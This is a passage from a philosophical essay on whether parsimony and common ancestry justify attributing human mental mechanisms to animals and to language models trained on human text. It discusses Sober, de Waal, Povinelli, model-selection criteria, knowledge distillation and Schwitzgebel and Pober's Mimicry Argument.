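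We can have good evidence for a common cause and still know little about what the cause is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from research on infants. At around 18 months, children begin to sort objects into categories without being asked and to want names for everything. At about the same age, they start to solve puzzles about hidden objects and to use the word "gone" for things that disappear. Some psychologists conclude from each pair of changes that the child has acquired a new way of representing that part of the world.

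The researchers found that the four changes correlate only within each pair, which is evidence that each pair has a common cause. This also counts against a general improvement in memory or attention as the explanation, because that should link all four changes. The child's new way of representing things is only one possible common cause of a pair, and it needs its own evidence.

### Simplicity as a prior probability

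So far, the connections between simplicity and truth have come from facts about the case, such as how often teachers use a drill. Some statisticians have tried to build in a preference for simplicity from the start. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities (probabilities before any data come in). Scientists could in principle consider infinitely many equations, and the probabilities of those equations must add up to 1, so the probabilities cannot all be equal. One option is to rank the equations by complexity and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Jeffreys later set the prior probability of a law at 2<sup>−k</sup>. He calculated k, a measure of the law's complexity, from the form of its equation and the size of the numbers in it.

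Karl Popper replied in 1959 that this contradicts the theory of probability. Setting c to 0 in the equation for a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², gives the equation for a straight line, y = a + bx, so the family of parabolas includes every straight line. The simpler hypothesis, that the true curve is a straight line, therefore cannot be more probable than the hypothesis that it belongs to the larger family.

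Requiring that c is not 0 in a parabola repairs the proposal, because the two families then no longer overlap. Popper's objection fails, but the claim that the line is more probable now means that c is more likely to be exactly 0 than to have some other value. That might be true, but it needs a reason. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Jeffreys's only argument for it is that nobody could learn from experience without some such assumption.

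The five assignments of mechanisms exclude one another, so they avoid the problem Popper found. But we still need a reason to give M in all three the highest prior probability. Pointing out that it has the fewest kinds of mechanism merely restates premise 4.

People sometimes call a hypothesis simpler because they know it is more common. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever, who might have a cold or a very rare flu that follows abduction by aliens. A doctor who diagnoses a cold because it is "the simplest explanation" is relying on how common colds are. Similarly, if someone knew that training usually gives language models human procedures, they could assign M a high prior probability in a new language model without counting mechanisms.

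### Simplicity and likelihood

In the example of the two pupils, simplicity mattered because the simpler hypothesis, that of one teacher, also had the higher likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observations. Sober thinks that parsimony in evolutionary biology likewise matters only to the extent that it reflects likelihood.

On this view, the behaviour itself does not support premise 4. Suppose M and A would each always produce the behaviour. Then the observation that humans, the animal and the language model all show it has a probability of 1 under all five assignments, so their likelihoods are equal. If A were less reliable, M would have an advantage because of its reliability, not because humans use it.

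As in Sober's example of the two urns, the human case matters only if there is a correlation. In terms of likelihood, that means:

Pr(humans have M, given that the other has M) > Pr(humans have M, given that the other has A)

A suitable common cause can make this true, but the condition doesn't specify how far apart the two probabilities are. If they are 0.51 and 0.50, the human case is evidence for M, but weak enough to ignore.

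### Simplicity and prediction

Simplicity can also be useful when the aim is to predict. Statisticians usually measure the simplicity of a statistical model by the number of its adjustable parameters, the numbers one can tune to fit the data. A curve with enough of them can pass through every data point, but then it follows the random errors as well and tends to predict new points badly. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data of the same sort. His criterion is usually written as

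AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data when those parameters have their best-fitting values. A lower AIC is better. A closer fit lowers it, and each extra parameter raises it by 2.

Suppose researchers give people, monkeys and a language model the same test of comparing quantities. A sensitivity parameter describes how quickly error rates fall as the ratio between the quantities grows. The researchers can fit one value to all the data or a separate value to each of the three. The table shows invented results, with two possible outcomes for the separate values.

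| Statistical model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| one shared value | 1 | −310 | 622 |
| three values, much better fit | 3 | −306.5 | 619 |
| three values, slightly better fit | 3 | −308.5 | 623 |

The AIC of the shared value is 2 × 1 + 2 × 310 = 622. Three separate values always fit at least as well as one, but their two extra parameters add 4 to the AIC. They therefore have the lower AIC only if they raise ln L by more than 2, which means making the data more than about 7.4 times as probable. They do so in the second row, where they make the data about 33 times as probable. In the third row the factor is only about 4.5, so the shared value has the lower AIC.

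The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can give a different answer because its penalty for each parameter is ln n instead of 2, where n is the number of observations. If the researchers had recorded 600 answers, the penalty would be about 6.4 per parameter, and the shared value would have the better BIC score in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster think the two criteria may serve different purposes, with AIC estimating how accurately a model will predict and BIC estimating how probable it is that the model is true. If so, a researcher who relies on AIC to defend premise 4 is using an estimate of predictive accuracy to settle a question about truth.

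If the shared value wins by either criterion, the researchers have learned that one number describes how all three respond to changes in ratio, which may help them predict new results. This does not show that all three share a mechanism. A cyclist and a car may both average 20 kilometres an hour across a busy city, and that one number will predict both journeys, although the cyclist has no engine. A win for three separate values would not show that the mechanisms differ either, because an adult and a child could have the same number system but with more noise in the child's. To infer a shared procedure from a shared value, the researchers would need evidence that the parameter measures the same thing in each case, such as the amount of noise in an internal magnitude.

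A shared description is still worth having. Sober (2009), in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, applies model selection to animal minds and thinks it helps explain why unifying different results is a virtue in a theory. A model that describes several data sets with the same few parameters is less able to fit the noise in each.

### Black ravens and background assumptions

The value of simplicity depends on assumptions about the case, whether simplicity bears on a prior probability, a likelihood or a prediction. Sober traces this point to a 1960s dispute between the philosopher Carl Hempel and the statistician I. J. Good. Hempel thought that seeing a black raven must confirm the generalisation that all ravens are black. He thought that a white shoe confirms it too, since the generalisation is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven".

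Good replied that with the right background knowledge, a black raven can be evidence against the generalisation. For example, suppose you know you live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first world also has 100 ravens, all black. The second has 1,000 black ravens and a single white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the generalisation is false.

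Hempel accepted that special knowledge could have this effect, but he asked his readers to imagine knowing only the colours of particular objects and whether they were ravens. He thought logic alone would then make the black raven a confirming case. Good answered that someone in that position could not say what the observation was evidence for. Sober thinks later work in philosophy and statistics has proved Good right. An observation confirms a hypothesis only relative to background assumptions, unless it logically settles the matter.

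The same is true of a match between humans and a language model, because agreement alone does not determine which way the evidence points. If two students give the same correct answers in an exam, that may be some evidence that both understood the subject. If they also make the same strange mistakes, and you know that one of them could see the other's paper, the closer match makes it less likely that he worked out the answers himself.

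Sober holds that every appeal to parsimony needs support from facts about the particular subject. Baker disagrees in part. He replies that the assumptions in the neutrino case do not themselves favour one neutrino over ten, and he thinks that any additive case would involve assumptions of the same form, whatever the subject. Even if he is right, this does not support the shared-mechanism inference, which is not an additive case. Sober denies that parsimony has a universal justification, but he thinks that scientists can often justify it in a particular context.

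Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, reach a similar conclusion about scientific models in general. They say it is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, since most such drugs may do nothing. But it would be odd to start by assuming that aspirin has no side effects, because everyone knows that aspirin affects the body. Whether the simpler assumption is a good starting point depends on what people already know about drugs.

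They also distinguish two forms of parsimony. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is compatible with few possible results. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, is simple only in the second sense, since it has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. The hypothesis that humans, monkeys and language models share one mechanism has few components, but if its defenders describe the mechanism loosely enough, it will be compatible with almost any pattern of errors.

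Counting parameters has also become a less reliable guide to prediction. Dubova and colleagues describe researchers fitting curves of increasing complexity to noisy data from a fairly simple curve with an x³ term. A curve of the right complexity predicted well, and one with terms up to x²⁰ predicted badly, as traditionally expected. But a curve with terms up to x¹⁰⁰⁰ predicted well again. This may be because the fitting procedure tends to find smooth curves among the many that fit, so some of the simplicity comes from the procedure rather than the number of parameters. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

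Dubova and colleagues conclude that a universal preference for simpler models can hold science back, partly because a model that is too simple may lead researchers to choose the wrong experiments. They describe a computer simulation in which artificial scientists tried to improve inaccurate models of their world. Those who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who designed experiments to confirm, refute or compare the models they already had. Researchers who assume that a language model compares quantities as people do run a similar risk if they test it only for effects already known in people.

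## Common ancestry as a reason to extend a mechanism to animals

Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Common ancestry can supply the connection that the shared-mechanism inference lacks, since biologists know a good deal about how traits pass from ancestors to descendants. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued from shared descent that parsimony favours explaining similar behaviour by similar minds. Sober then worked out which assumptions this argument needs and how widely it applies.

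### De Waal's argument

De Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, describes a chimpanzee named Georgia at the primate centre where he worked. When she saw visitors coming, she would fill her mouth with water and mix with the rest of the colony, waiting minutes if necessary, until the visitors were close enough to spray. He recalls looking her in the eye, pointing at her and telling her he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. He credits her with intentions, a taste for mischief and some understanding of what he was aware of.

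A behaviourist would say that Georgia sprayed people because their surprise had rewarded her for it. De Waal objects that few researchers explain a human prankster purely in that way. He makes the same complaint about how sceptics explained the behaviour of Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago. When a three-year-old boy fell into her enclosure, she picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door. Sceptics pointed out that people had raised her and had used a stuffed animal to teach her parental skills, so she might have acted from a confused maternal instinct. De Waal thinks it unlikely that she mistook a blond boy in a red T-shirt for a young gorilla, especially with her own infant on her back.

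Critics usually object that such descriptions assume too much. De Waal replies by distinguishing two kinds of parsimony, a distinction that a passage reproduced on the blog Contrapunk (2016) traces to his 1991 work. Cognitive parsimony favours the less demanding mental process, such as conditioning over deliberate deception. Evolutionary parsimony favours the explanation that requires less evolutionary change. If closely related species act alike for different reasons, different processes must have evolved within a few million years, which the passage calls "a wildly uneconomic assumption".

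De Waal has stated his conclusion with varying confidence. In 1997 he wrote that if two closely related species act in the same way, their mental processes are "probably the same, too". In a later book, quoted in Quartz's *What the study of animal emotions shows us about being human*, he says that related species that act similarly in similar circumstances "must be similarly motivated".

For de Waal, however, whether two species "act the same" depends on the part the behaviour plays in each species' life as well as on how it looks. A grinning rhesus monkey may look delighted, but rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when something intimidates them. A chimpanzee that runs at another with loud grunts may be greeting it.

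### Counting changes on a family tree

Biologists have their own version of de Waal's idea, called cladistic parsimony. They prefer the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes of trait along the family tree. All living birds have wings, for example, so biologists infer that their common ancestor had wings. Otherwise wings would have had to evolve more than once. Evolution may still have involved more changes than the preferred hypothesis requires.

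Sober applies this method to minds. Suppose humans and a related animal both show B, M produces it in humans, and the animal has either M or A. Suppose also that an ancestor that lived before the two lineages split did not show B and so had neither mechanism. If both species have M, one change is enough, because M could have evolved once before the split and passed down both lineages. If humans have M and the animal has A, both mechanisms had to evolve, which takes at least two changes.

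The result depends on what the early ancestor was like. The table shows the smallest number of changes in each case.

| Early ancestor | M in both species | M in humans, A in the animal |
|---|---|---|
| neither M nor A | 1 | 2 |
| M | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |

If the ancestor already had A, the animal may have kept it while humans changed, and the hypothesis of a shared M loses its advantage.

Biologists infer what an ancestor did by looking at more distant relatives. If those relatives all lack a behaviour that humans and chimpanzees share, the early ancestor of the whole group probably lacked it too. *Chimpocentrism and reconstructions of human evolution (a timely reminder)* warns against assuming that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was like a living chimpanzee. Someone who assumes this and also believes that chimpanzees have A will conclude that the ancestor had A. They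 will then find that parsimony favours neither hypothesis, but only because of these assumptions.

### From a count to evidence

A low count is not evidence in itself, since evolution need not take the shortest route. Because Sober thinks that parsimony matters here only to the extent that it reflects likelihood, he has to show that M in humans is more probable if the animal has M than if it has A. He gives three assumptions that are enough:

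- heritability: a descendant is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor had A
- chance: all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1
- independence: once the lineages have split, what evolves in one makes no difference to what evolves in the other

A trait is heritable in this sense if descendants of those who have it are more likely to have it than others are, even if most of them don't. Most children of violinists may never learn the violin, but they are still more likely to play it than other children are. Sober accepts that independence has exceptions, because one species can affect how another evolves. For instance, people have bred dogs to respond to them.

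Sober calls humans "Self" and the related animal "Other". With a vertical bar for "given that", his result is:

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

This is the correlation that the human case needs if it is to be evidence about the animal. A short formula shows how the assumptions produce it. Let p be the probability that the common ancestor had M, and suppose that it otherwise had A. For each lineage, let h be the probability that the descendant has M if the ancestor had M, minus the probability that it has M if the ancestor had A. Then:

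Pr(both have M) − Pr(Self has M) × Pr(Other has M) = p(1 − p) × h<sub>Self</sub> × h<sub>Other</sub>

The left-hand side is positive if the presence of M in one species makes M more probable in the other, and zero if it doesn't change that probability. The formula holds because the lineages are independent once the ancestor's mechanism is fixed. The chance assumption makes p(1 − p) positive, and heritability makes both values of h positive.

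Suppose the ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and that each lineage keeps its mechanism with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other. If the animal has M, the ancestor had M with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1. Humans could have M because they kept it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because they switched to it from A (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the probability that they have it is 0.82. If the animal has A, the probability that humans have M is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

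Finding M in humans therefore multiplies the odds that the animal has M by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. If each lineage keeps its mechanism with probability 0.6, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48, and the odds rise by only about 8 per cent. At 0.5, a lineage is as likely to switch mechanisms as to keep the one it has, so its present mechanism is no evidence of its ancestor's. Both figures are then 0.5, and finding M in humans does not change the odds for the animal. The number of changes is the same in all these cases, so it does not measure the strength of the evidence.

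We can't tell from a behaviour how reliably a lineage keeps the mechanism behind it. Sober notes that either can be heritable without the other. A lineage could, for instance, keep a behaviour while its mechanism changed. He suggests looking at other individuals whose mechanisms we already have some opinion about and checking how they are related. He argues that this is not circular, because the incremental question lets us start with some opinions about other minds. But he gives no estimate for any mental state, and he leaves open whether the human case is strong or weak evidence.

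### Why closeness usually matters

De Waal adds that the argument is strongest for close relatives. Probabilities can express this, but a count of changes can't, because a shared M requires one fewer change however long ago the two lineages split. Suppose again that the ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and that a lineage has a 0.9 probability of keeping its mechanism through any one period. Over several periods it may switch more than once. The table shows how the evidence weakens as the split gets older.

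| Periods since the split | Pr(Self has M, given Other has M) | Pr(Self has M, given Other has A) | Odds on M multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.06 |

The calculation assumes that all lineages change at the same rate. Sober points out that without such an assumption, a closer relative need not be better evidence. If chimpanzees had changed quickly since their lineage split from ours, while gorillas had hardly changed, the human case could be a better guide to gorillas than to chimpanzees.

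Rapid change in the human lineage would weaken the inference from humans to every other species. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, stress how much humans have changed since the split from chimpanzees, citing a reshaped pelvis, new hand muscles, a brain three times the size and natural language. They suggest it would be no surprise if the mind had changed too. If the human lineage kept its mechanism with a probability of only 0.6, and the chimpanzee lineage with 0.9, the figures of 0.82 and 0.18 would become 0.58 and 0.42.

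De Waal replies, in effect, that humans are no more exceptional in anatomy, physiology and neurology than an elephant or a platypus is in its own way. Neither argument gives a figure for a particular mechanism. We can learn little from a new pelvis about why people comfort their children, and an ordinary nervous system could still contain a few new procedures.

Another reason De Waal trusts comparisons with apes is that their senses are essentially the same as ours. A bat perceives the world through reflected sound, and a star-nosed mole feels its way with 22 tentacles around its nostrils. It is harder to work out what such an animal is responding to, and so whether it is doing the same thing as a person.

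### When the count is a tie

Some species of ants raid the nests of other ants and carry off the young, which grow up to work for the raiders. Biologists call this slave-making, and people have enslaved one another too. But many species more closely related to humans, or to these ants, do not, so the hypothesis with the fewest changes is that the behaviour evolved separately in each. Two changes are then needed whether both species have M or humans have M and ants have A. Parsimony therefore gives no reason to think that the ants' motives resemble ours, and Sober counts this in favour of his analysis.

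Comparing probabilities gives the same result as the count. If the common ancestor of ants and humans had neither mechanism, and the two lineages then evolved independently, the mechanism in one is no evidence about the mechanism in the other. Parsimony therefore supports extending a mechanism only when the behaviour is homologous. Extending the approximate number system from humans to monkeys on this basis requires reason to think that their common ancestor could already compare quantities.

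Known differences between brains can also remove the advantage. Suppose humans produce B by one brain process and the animal by another, and their early ancestor had neither. The brain then had to change at least twice, whatever the animal's mental state. If the animal shares M, M might have evolved with one process and survived when a lineage switched to the other. If the animal has A instead, one process might produce M and the other A. Sober does not count the arrival of M or A as a further change, because it comes with the change in the brain, so the hypotheses tie.

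The animal may still have M despite the tie, since different physical parts can carry out the same procedure. Sober restricts the point to relevant differences, which here means differences in the parts that produce B. Without this restriction, a critic could defeat every argument of this kind, because no two species have identical brains.

The last tie concerns an ability that builds on another. An animal with first-order intentionality has beliefs and desires about things like food and predators. One with second-order intentionality also has beliefs and desires about mental states, such as the belief that another animal has seen the food. Suppose that chimpanzees have the first-order kind, that an early ancestor had neither, and that the second-order kind can evolve only where the first-order kind already exists. Two evolutionary changes are then enough whether or not chimpanzees share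 the second-order kind with humans. Both kinds could have evolved before the two lineages split, or the first-order kind could have evolved before the split and the second-order kind in humans after it.

The count favours M over A because an animal without M needs A to produce the behaviour, and A has to evolve too. A chimpanzee without thoughts about minds needs no substitute for them unless it does something that such thoughts would explain. Sober concludes that parsimony does not settle the question until researchers find such behaviour.

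A tie in the count can still leave some evidence. We may be confident that the common ancestor of humans and ants did not make slaves, but we do not know whether the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could think about minds. If that ability is heritable in Sober's sense and his other two assumptions hold, its presence in humans makes it more probable in chimpanzees, even though the count is two against two. Since Sober justifies the count by likelihood, we should follow the likelihoods when the two conflict. How much difference they make depends partly on how probable it is that the common ancestor had the ability.

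### Empathy in chimpanzees

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out de Waal's argument that chimpanzees feel empathy. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do it because they feel empathy. One might infer that their last common ancestor also comforted its young out of empathy, and so that chimpanzees do too. Alternatively, chimpanzees may find an infant's crying unpleasant and have learned to stop it by holding the infant.

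The human case raises the probability of empathy in chimpanzees, but may still leave it less likely than not. Suppose there is only a 0.05 probability that the common ancestor comforted its young out of empathy rather than by the alternative mechanism, and that each lineage keeps its mechanism with probability 0.9. Before we consider the human case, the probability of empathy in chimpanzees, as in humans, is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The probability that both species have it is 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.05. Given that humans have empathy, the probability that chimpanzees do is 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36.

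The human case has more than doubled the probability that the chimpanzees have empathy, but they are still more likely to lack it. If the ancestor had been equally likely to have either mechanism, the probability would have risen from 0.5 to 0.82. De Waal's "probably" is justified in that example but not in the one with 0.05, although the behaviour and the family tree are the same in both.

Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts that de Waal's hypotheses are more parsimonious than their rivals in the cladistic sense. De Waal also claims that this is enough to make them more probable, which Sober calls "dubious". Sober does accept that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it.

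De Waal also has evidence that does not depend on the comparison with humans. He reports that a chimpanzee will put an arm around the victim of an attack and pat his back, and that bonobos have led companions new to a zoo building through its corridors by the hand. A dislike of crying doesn't obviously explain why bonobos would guide newcomers. Such observations can help answer the absolute question.

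### A new human system beneath old behaviour

De Waal's argument assumes that humans know which mental process produces their own behaviour. Povinelli and Giambrone (1999), in *Inferring Other Minds*, questioned whether that process is as old as the behaviour. They suggested that a new system for representing minds may have evolved in the human lineage "without radically altering our basic behavior patterns". If so, humans and animals could have inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor even though the human thoughts that go with it are recent.

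With Jesse Bering, they developed this suggestion into the "reinterpretation hypothesis" in *Toward a Science of Other Minds* (2000). They propose that deception, grudges and reconciliation were fully in operation before humans could represent the mental states behind them, and that humans later acquired this ability and applied it to behaviour they already shared with other primates.

Povinelli and Vonk argue that an appeal to biological parsimony "will not help" to show that chimpanzees think as we do. They draw a comparison with echolocation. Some bats echolocate although their closest living relatives do not, and the systems they use for it work alongside others they share with those relatives. The example shows that close relatives can differ, which Sober's account allows, but it doesn't show that kinship is no evidence. Learning that one species of bat echolocates is still a better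 reason to expect echolocation in a closely related bat than in a horse.

The hypothesis casts more doubt on premise 2 of the shared-mechanism inference, that M produces B in humans. A woman who hugs a crying friend may think that he feels lonely and give that as her reason. Povinelli and his colleagues accept that such thoughts sometimes prompt behaviour, but suggest that in many cases the thoughts may only regulate it or provide a convenient description of it. If an older process prompted the hug, that process is M, and a chimpanzee that hugs a companion may well share it. De Waal would then be right that the same mechanism produces both hugs, but it would not be the one the woman describes.

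The objection applies only to thoughts about minds. Povinelli and his colleagues count emotions, desires and plans as first-order states, so chimpanzees could have them without ever thinking about anyone's mental states. Under this hypothesis, Georgia could still have intended to spray the visitors and enjoyed it. The hypothesis casts doubt on de Waal's further suggestion that she understood what he was aware of. She might instead have learned that people who stare and point at her are hard to surprise.

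Sober replies that Povinelli and Giambrone do not deny that thinking about minds makes people today behave differently from chimpanzees. He takes them to claim that this ability may have had little or no effect on behaviour when it first appeared, and led to larger differences later. Researchers can therefore look for these later kinds of behaviour in chimpanzees. If they found one, parsimony would favour explaining it by thoughts about minds, as in humans, rather than by some other mechanism.

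This reply works for behaviour that requires thoughts about minds, but it gives little support in cases of deception, reconciliation or consolation, which may be older than such thoughts. Sober says that if humans produce a behaviour sometimes with second-order intentionality and sometimes without, observing it in chimpanzees leaves the count tied. His reply therefore shows that the question can be tested, but also that much of the behaviour de Waal describes cannot show that apes think about minds.

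Povinelli later argued that the tests have not worked either. *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020) starts from the premise that thoughts about things nobody can perceive, such as beliefs or forces, depend on representations of things one can perceive. An ape that thinks "she can't see me" must also have noticed that the other ape's face is turned away, and noticing this may be enough to guide what it does. Povinelli holds that such representations are enough to explain all the results offered as evidence of higher-order thought in animals.

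Sober's reply applies only if some possible test could avoid this problem. For him, it is enough that the behaviour is probable if the animal has thoughts about minds and improbable, though not necessarily impossible, if it doesn't. In 2003 Povinelli and Vonk themselves described an experiment that they thought could, in theory, meet this standard.

Evolution may also give a reason to expect differences in behaviour. According to Clatterbuck and Sober, C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, believed that a new mental faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. A faculty that never changed behaviour would be unlikely to bring one. If Morgan was right, the ability to think about minds must have changed behaviour in some way as it spread.

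This supports Sober's reply only if Morgan's belief is true, and defending Morgan's argument is not Clatterbuck and Sober's main aim. A faculty can also spread by chance, or as a side effect of another useful trait, such as a larger brain. Even if the faculty did bring an advantage, it may have done so through behaviour that researchers have not compared. People do many things that chimpanzees do not, and it is hard to tell which of them depend on thinking about minds and which on language or a better memory.

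## Language models that learned from human text

Language models and people have no common ancestor, which is why Sober doubted that we can extend a mental state from ourselves to computers. But ancestry is only one example of the connection that the inference needs, and Sober lists several others that don't depend on genes. Children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, although there is no gene for Korean. A mother passes immunity to her baby through her milk. Two students of the same teacher will resemble each other if students resemble their teachers. And if flu is spreading through one community but not another, my having it is evidence that my neighbour does too.

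Of the examples on Sober's list, training on human text looks most like teaching. A language model learns from what people have written and ends up writing much as they do, so a defender of the inference can appeal to that example. But the examples differ in what is passed on. Two neighbours with flu are ill for the same reason because they caught the same virus, whereas two students of the same teacher may have learned her answers without learning how she reached them. Training on text might likewise transmit M itself, or only what M has produced.

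### From a human mechanism to a model's behaviour

The causal path from people to a model has four steps:

1. M leads people to say and do certain things.
2. Some of this ends up in text, in their own words or in other people's descriptions of them.
3. Developers train a network to predict the text.
4. The trained network contains some mechanism, which produces B.

After the second step, M can affect the model only through the text. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the text, and it would make the same adjustments for the same text whatever went on in the writer's head. Some mechanisms may be easier for a network to learn than others, but that depends on the network and the text, and training doesn't test whether the learned mechanism matches the writer's.

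Suppose people had written exactly the same words by using A instead of M. Developers who trained the same network on those words would have got the same model. The fact that humans have M is therefore evidence about the model only if M leaves some mark on the text that A would be less likely to leave, such as a characteristic kind of mistake. Call this mark T. If the human mechanism affects the model only through T, then:

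Pr(model has M | humans have M) − Pr(model has M | humans have A)
= [Pr(T | humans have M) − Pr(T | humans have A)] × [Pr(model has M | T) − Pr(model has M | no T)]

The first bracket measures how much the human mechanism affects whether T appears in the text, and the second measures how much T helps to produce M in the model. Suppose T has a probability of 0.9 if humans have M and 0.6 if they have A, while the model acquires M with probability 0.5 if T is in the text and 0.3 if it is not. The product of the brackets is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the model has M with probability 0.48 if humans have M and 0.42 if they have A. This is a weak connection, and there is none if either bracket is zero.

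The first bracket is probably small for comparing quantities. People use the approximate number system for quick judgements, which they seldom write down. Someone who writes that 900 metres is less than two kilometres would write the same sentence whether they compared two noisy magnitudes or converted the units. The bracket may be larger for emotions, because people write a lot about what fear and anger make them do.

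### Copying outputs from another network

Researchers can study the second half of the path more directly when one network learns from another, because they can look inside both. In "knowledge distillation", developers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, with its student DistilGPT2, which has 82 million. Both models had to continue a series of numbers spread through filler sentences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They disabled components to find out which ones each model needed, then worked out what those components did.

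Both models had an attention head for finding the next number in the series. The teacher also had a head that attended to earlier numbers, but the researchers found no counterpart in the student. The student also combined several functions in single components and depended more heavily on fewer components. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs of models.

DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as its teacher, so it could hardly have kept everything, and a student of the same size might have kept more. Other conditions favoured copying, since the student had the same general design as the teacher and distillation normally trains a student on the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next words. A language model that learns from people differs far more from a brain than DistilGPT2 does from its teacher, and it is trained only on the word the writer chose.

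*Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes a way to transfer more of a teacher model's mechanism to a student model. Training on outputs alone leaves open how the student does the task, so the method adds a training objective that rewards making particular internal circuits in the student work like the teacher's. Ordinary training on human text has no such objective. The paper reports that the method transferred mechanisms and that the students did better than those trained on outputs alone.

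### How much a trained match is worth

Suppose we give M a probability of 0.2 and A a probability of 0.8 before observing a model's behaviour, and the model then shows B. How much this should change our minds depends on whether training aimed at B, either because developers rewarded it or because it is very common in human text. The table compares the two cases using invented probabilities.

| Training | Pr(B if the model has M) | Pr(B if the model has A) | Pr(M) before | Pr(M) after |
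|---|---|---|---|---|
| aimed at B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| did not aim at B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the probability of M and B together is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the probability of A and B together is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. Given B, the probability of M is therefore 0.19/(0.19 + 0.72), or about 0.21. In that row, training adjusts the weights until the model shows B, so a successfully trained model will show B whichever mechanism it has. In the second row, nothing pushed a model with A towards B, so B is unlikely unless the model has M.

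A language model trained on human text is therefore not an independent third case alongside humans and monkeys. When it behaves like a human, the match is mainly evidence that the training worked. Similarly, a historian who finds the same date in two chronicles learns little from the second if its author copied the first.

Experimenters train monkeys too. They reward a monkey for choosing the larger quantity, but not for making more mistakes at the same ratios where students do, so the pattern of mistakes is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the success is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws a similar contrast about pain. Nobody supposes an injured animal learned to behave as if in pain by imitating other creatures in pain, but a language model learned to write about pain by imitating such creatures. The paper uses Shevlin's term for such models, "anthropomimetic".

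The table's rows are two ends of a scale. People rarely write down mistaken comparisons of quantities, so a model that makes more mistakes as two quantities get closer is probably nearer to the second row. But 0.2 would then be too low for A, since rules of thumb about numbers and units seem able to produce the same pattern.

### The Mimicry Argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) turn this kind of doubt into a general argument about consciousness. The argument has the same structure if one substitutes M for consciousness.

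They begin with mimicry in biology. In the standard example, viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs, which are toxic, because predators that avoid monarchs then avoid viceroys as well. Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry by three features:

- S1 is an observable feature of the original, such as the monarch's wing pattern.
- F is a further feature that S1 normally indicates in the original, such as being toxic.
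- S2 is the matching observable feature of the mimic, such as the viceroy's wing pattern.

A mimic has a feature, S2, because S2 resembles another feature, S1, and because of how some receiver reacts to the resemblance. The receiver treats S1 as a sign of a further feature, F. For the viceroy butterfly, the receiver is a predator. The viceroy is a mimic because the resemblance and the predator's reaction to it explain its wings better than any toxicity of its own would.

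The receiver doesn't have to be fooled. A parrot's owner, for example, knows that a bird is talking. The mimic may also have F, as a viceroy butterfly would if it were toxic to some predator. But not all imitation is mimicry. Someone who follows your route across stepping stones to keep their feet dry is only imitating you, because nobody's reaction explains where they step.

A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a simple mimic. People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone, but the toy says it because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober think language models have the same structure. If ChatGPT answers that the capital of California is Sacramento, its words match what people write, and people who write this normally know it. The match with human text is enough to explain the answer, so we cannot assume that ChatGPT knows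 it too.

Their Mimicry Argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cases of mimicry, the fact that the mimic has S2 is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics, which means that they have observable features suggestive of consciousness, and that the best explanation of those features is that they copy another system's for the sake of a receiver.
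3. Therefore we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from features that normally indicate consciousness in humans.

The first premise follows fairly directly from the definition, because F plays no part in the explanation of S2. The second is more disputable. Schwitzgebel and Pober support it by pointing out that training on text selects only for similarity to human text, so if the text were different, the model's answers would be different even if the world were the same. They accept that later training complicates this, because developers may also reward correct answers and successful actions. Some systems also include parts such as calculators, which do not copy anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober still think that models produce human-like text mainly because of the patterns they learned first.

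If developers started training models mainly by rewarding success in the world, the argument would no longer apply. We would then have to ask whether people and models had reached the same solution independently. For a model trained both on human text and through such rewards, the answer may differ between behaviours. Copying seems to explain a sympathetic tone well, but it seems to explain poorly a proof that no person had written.

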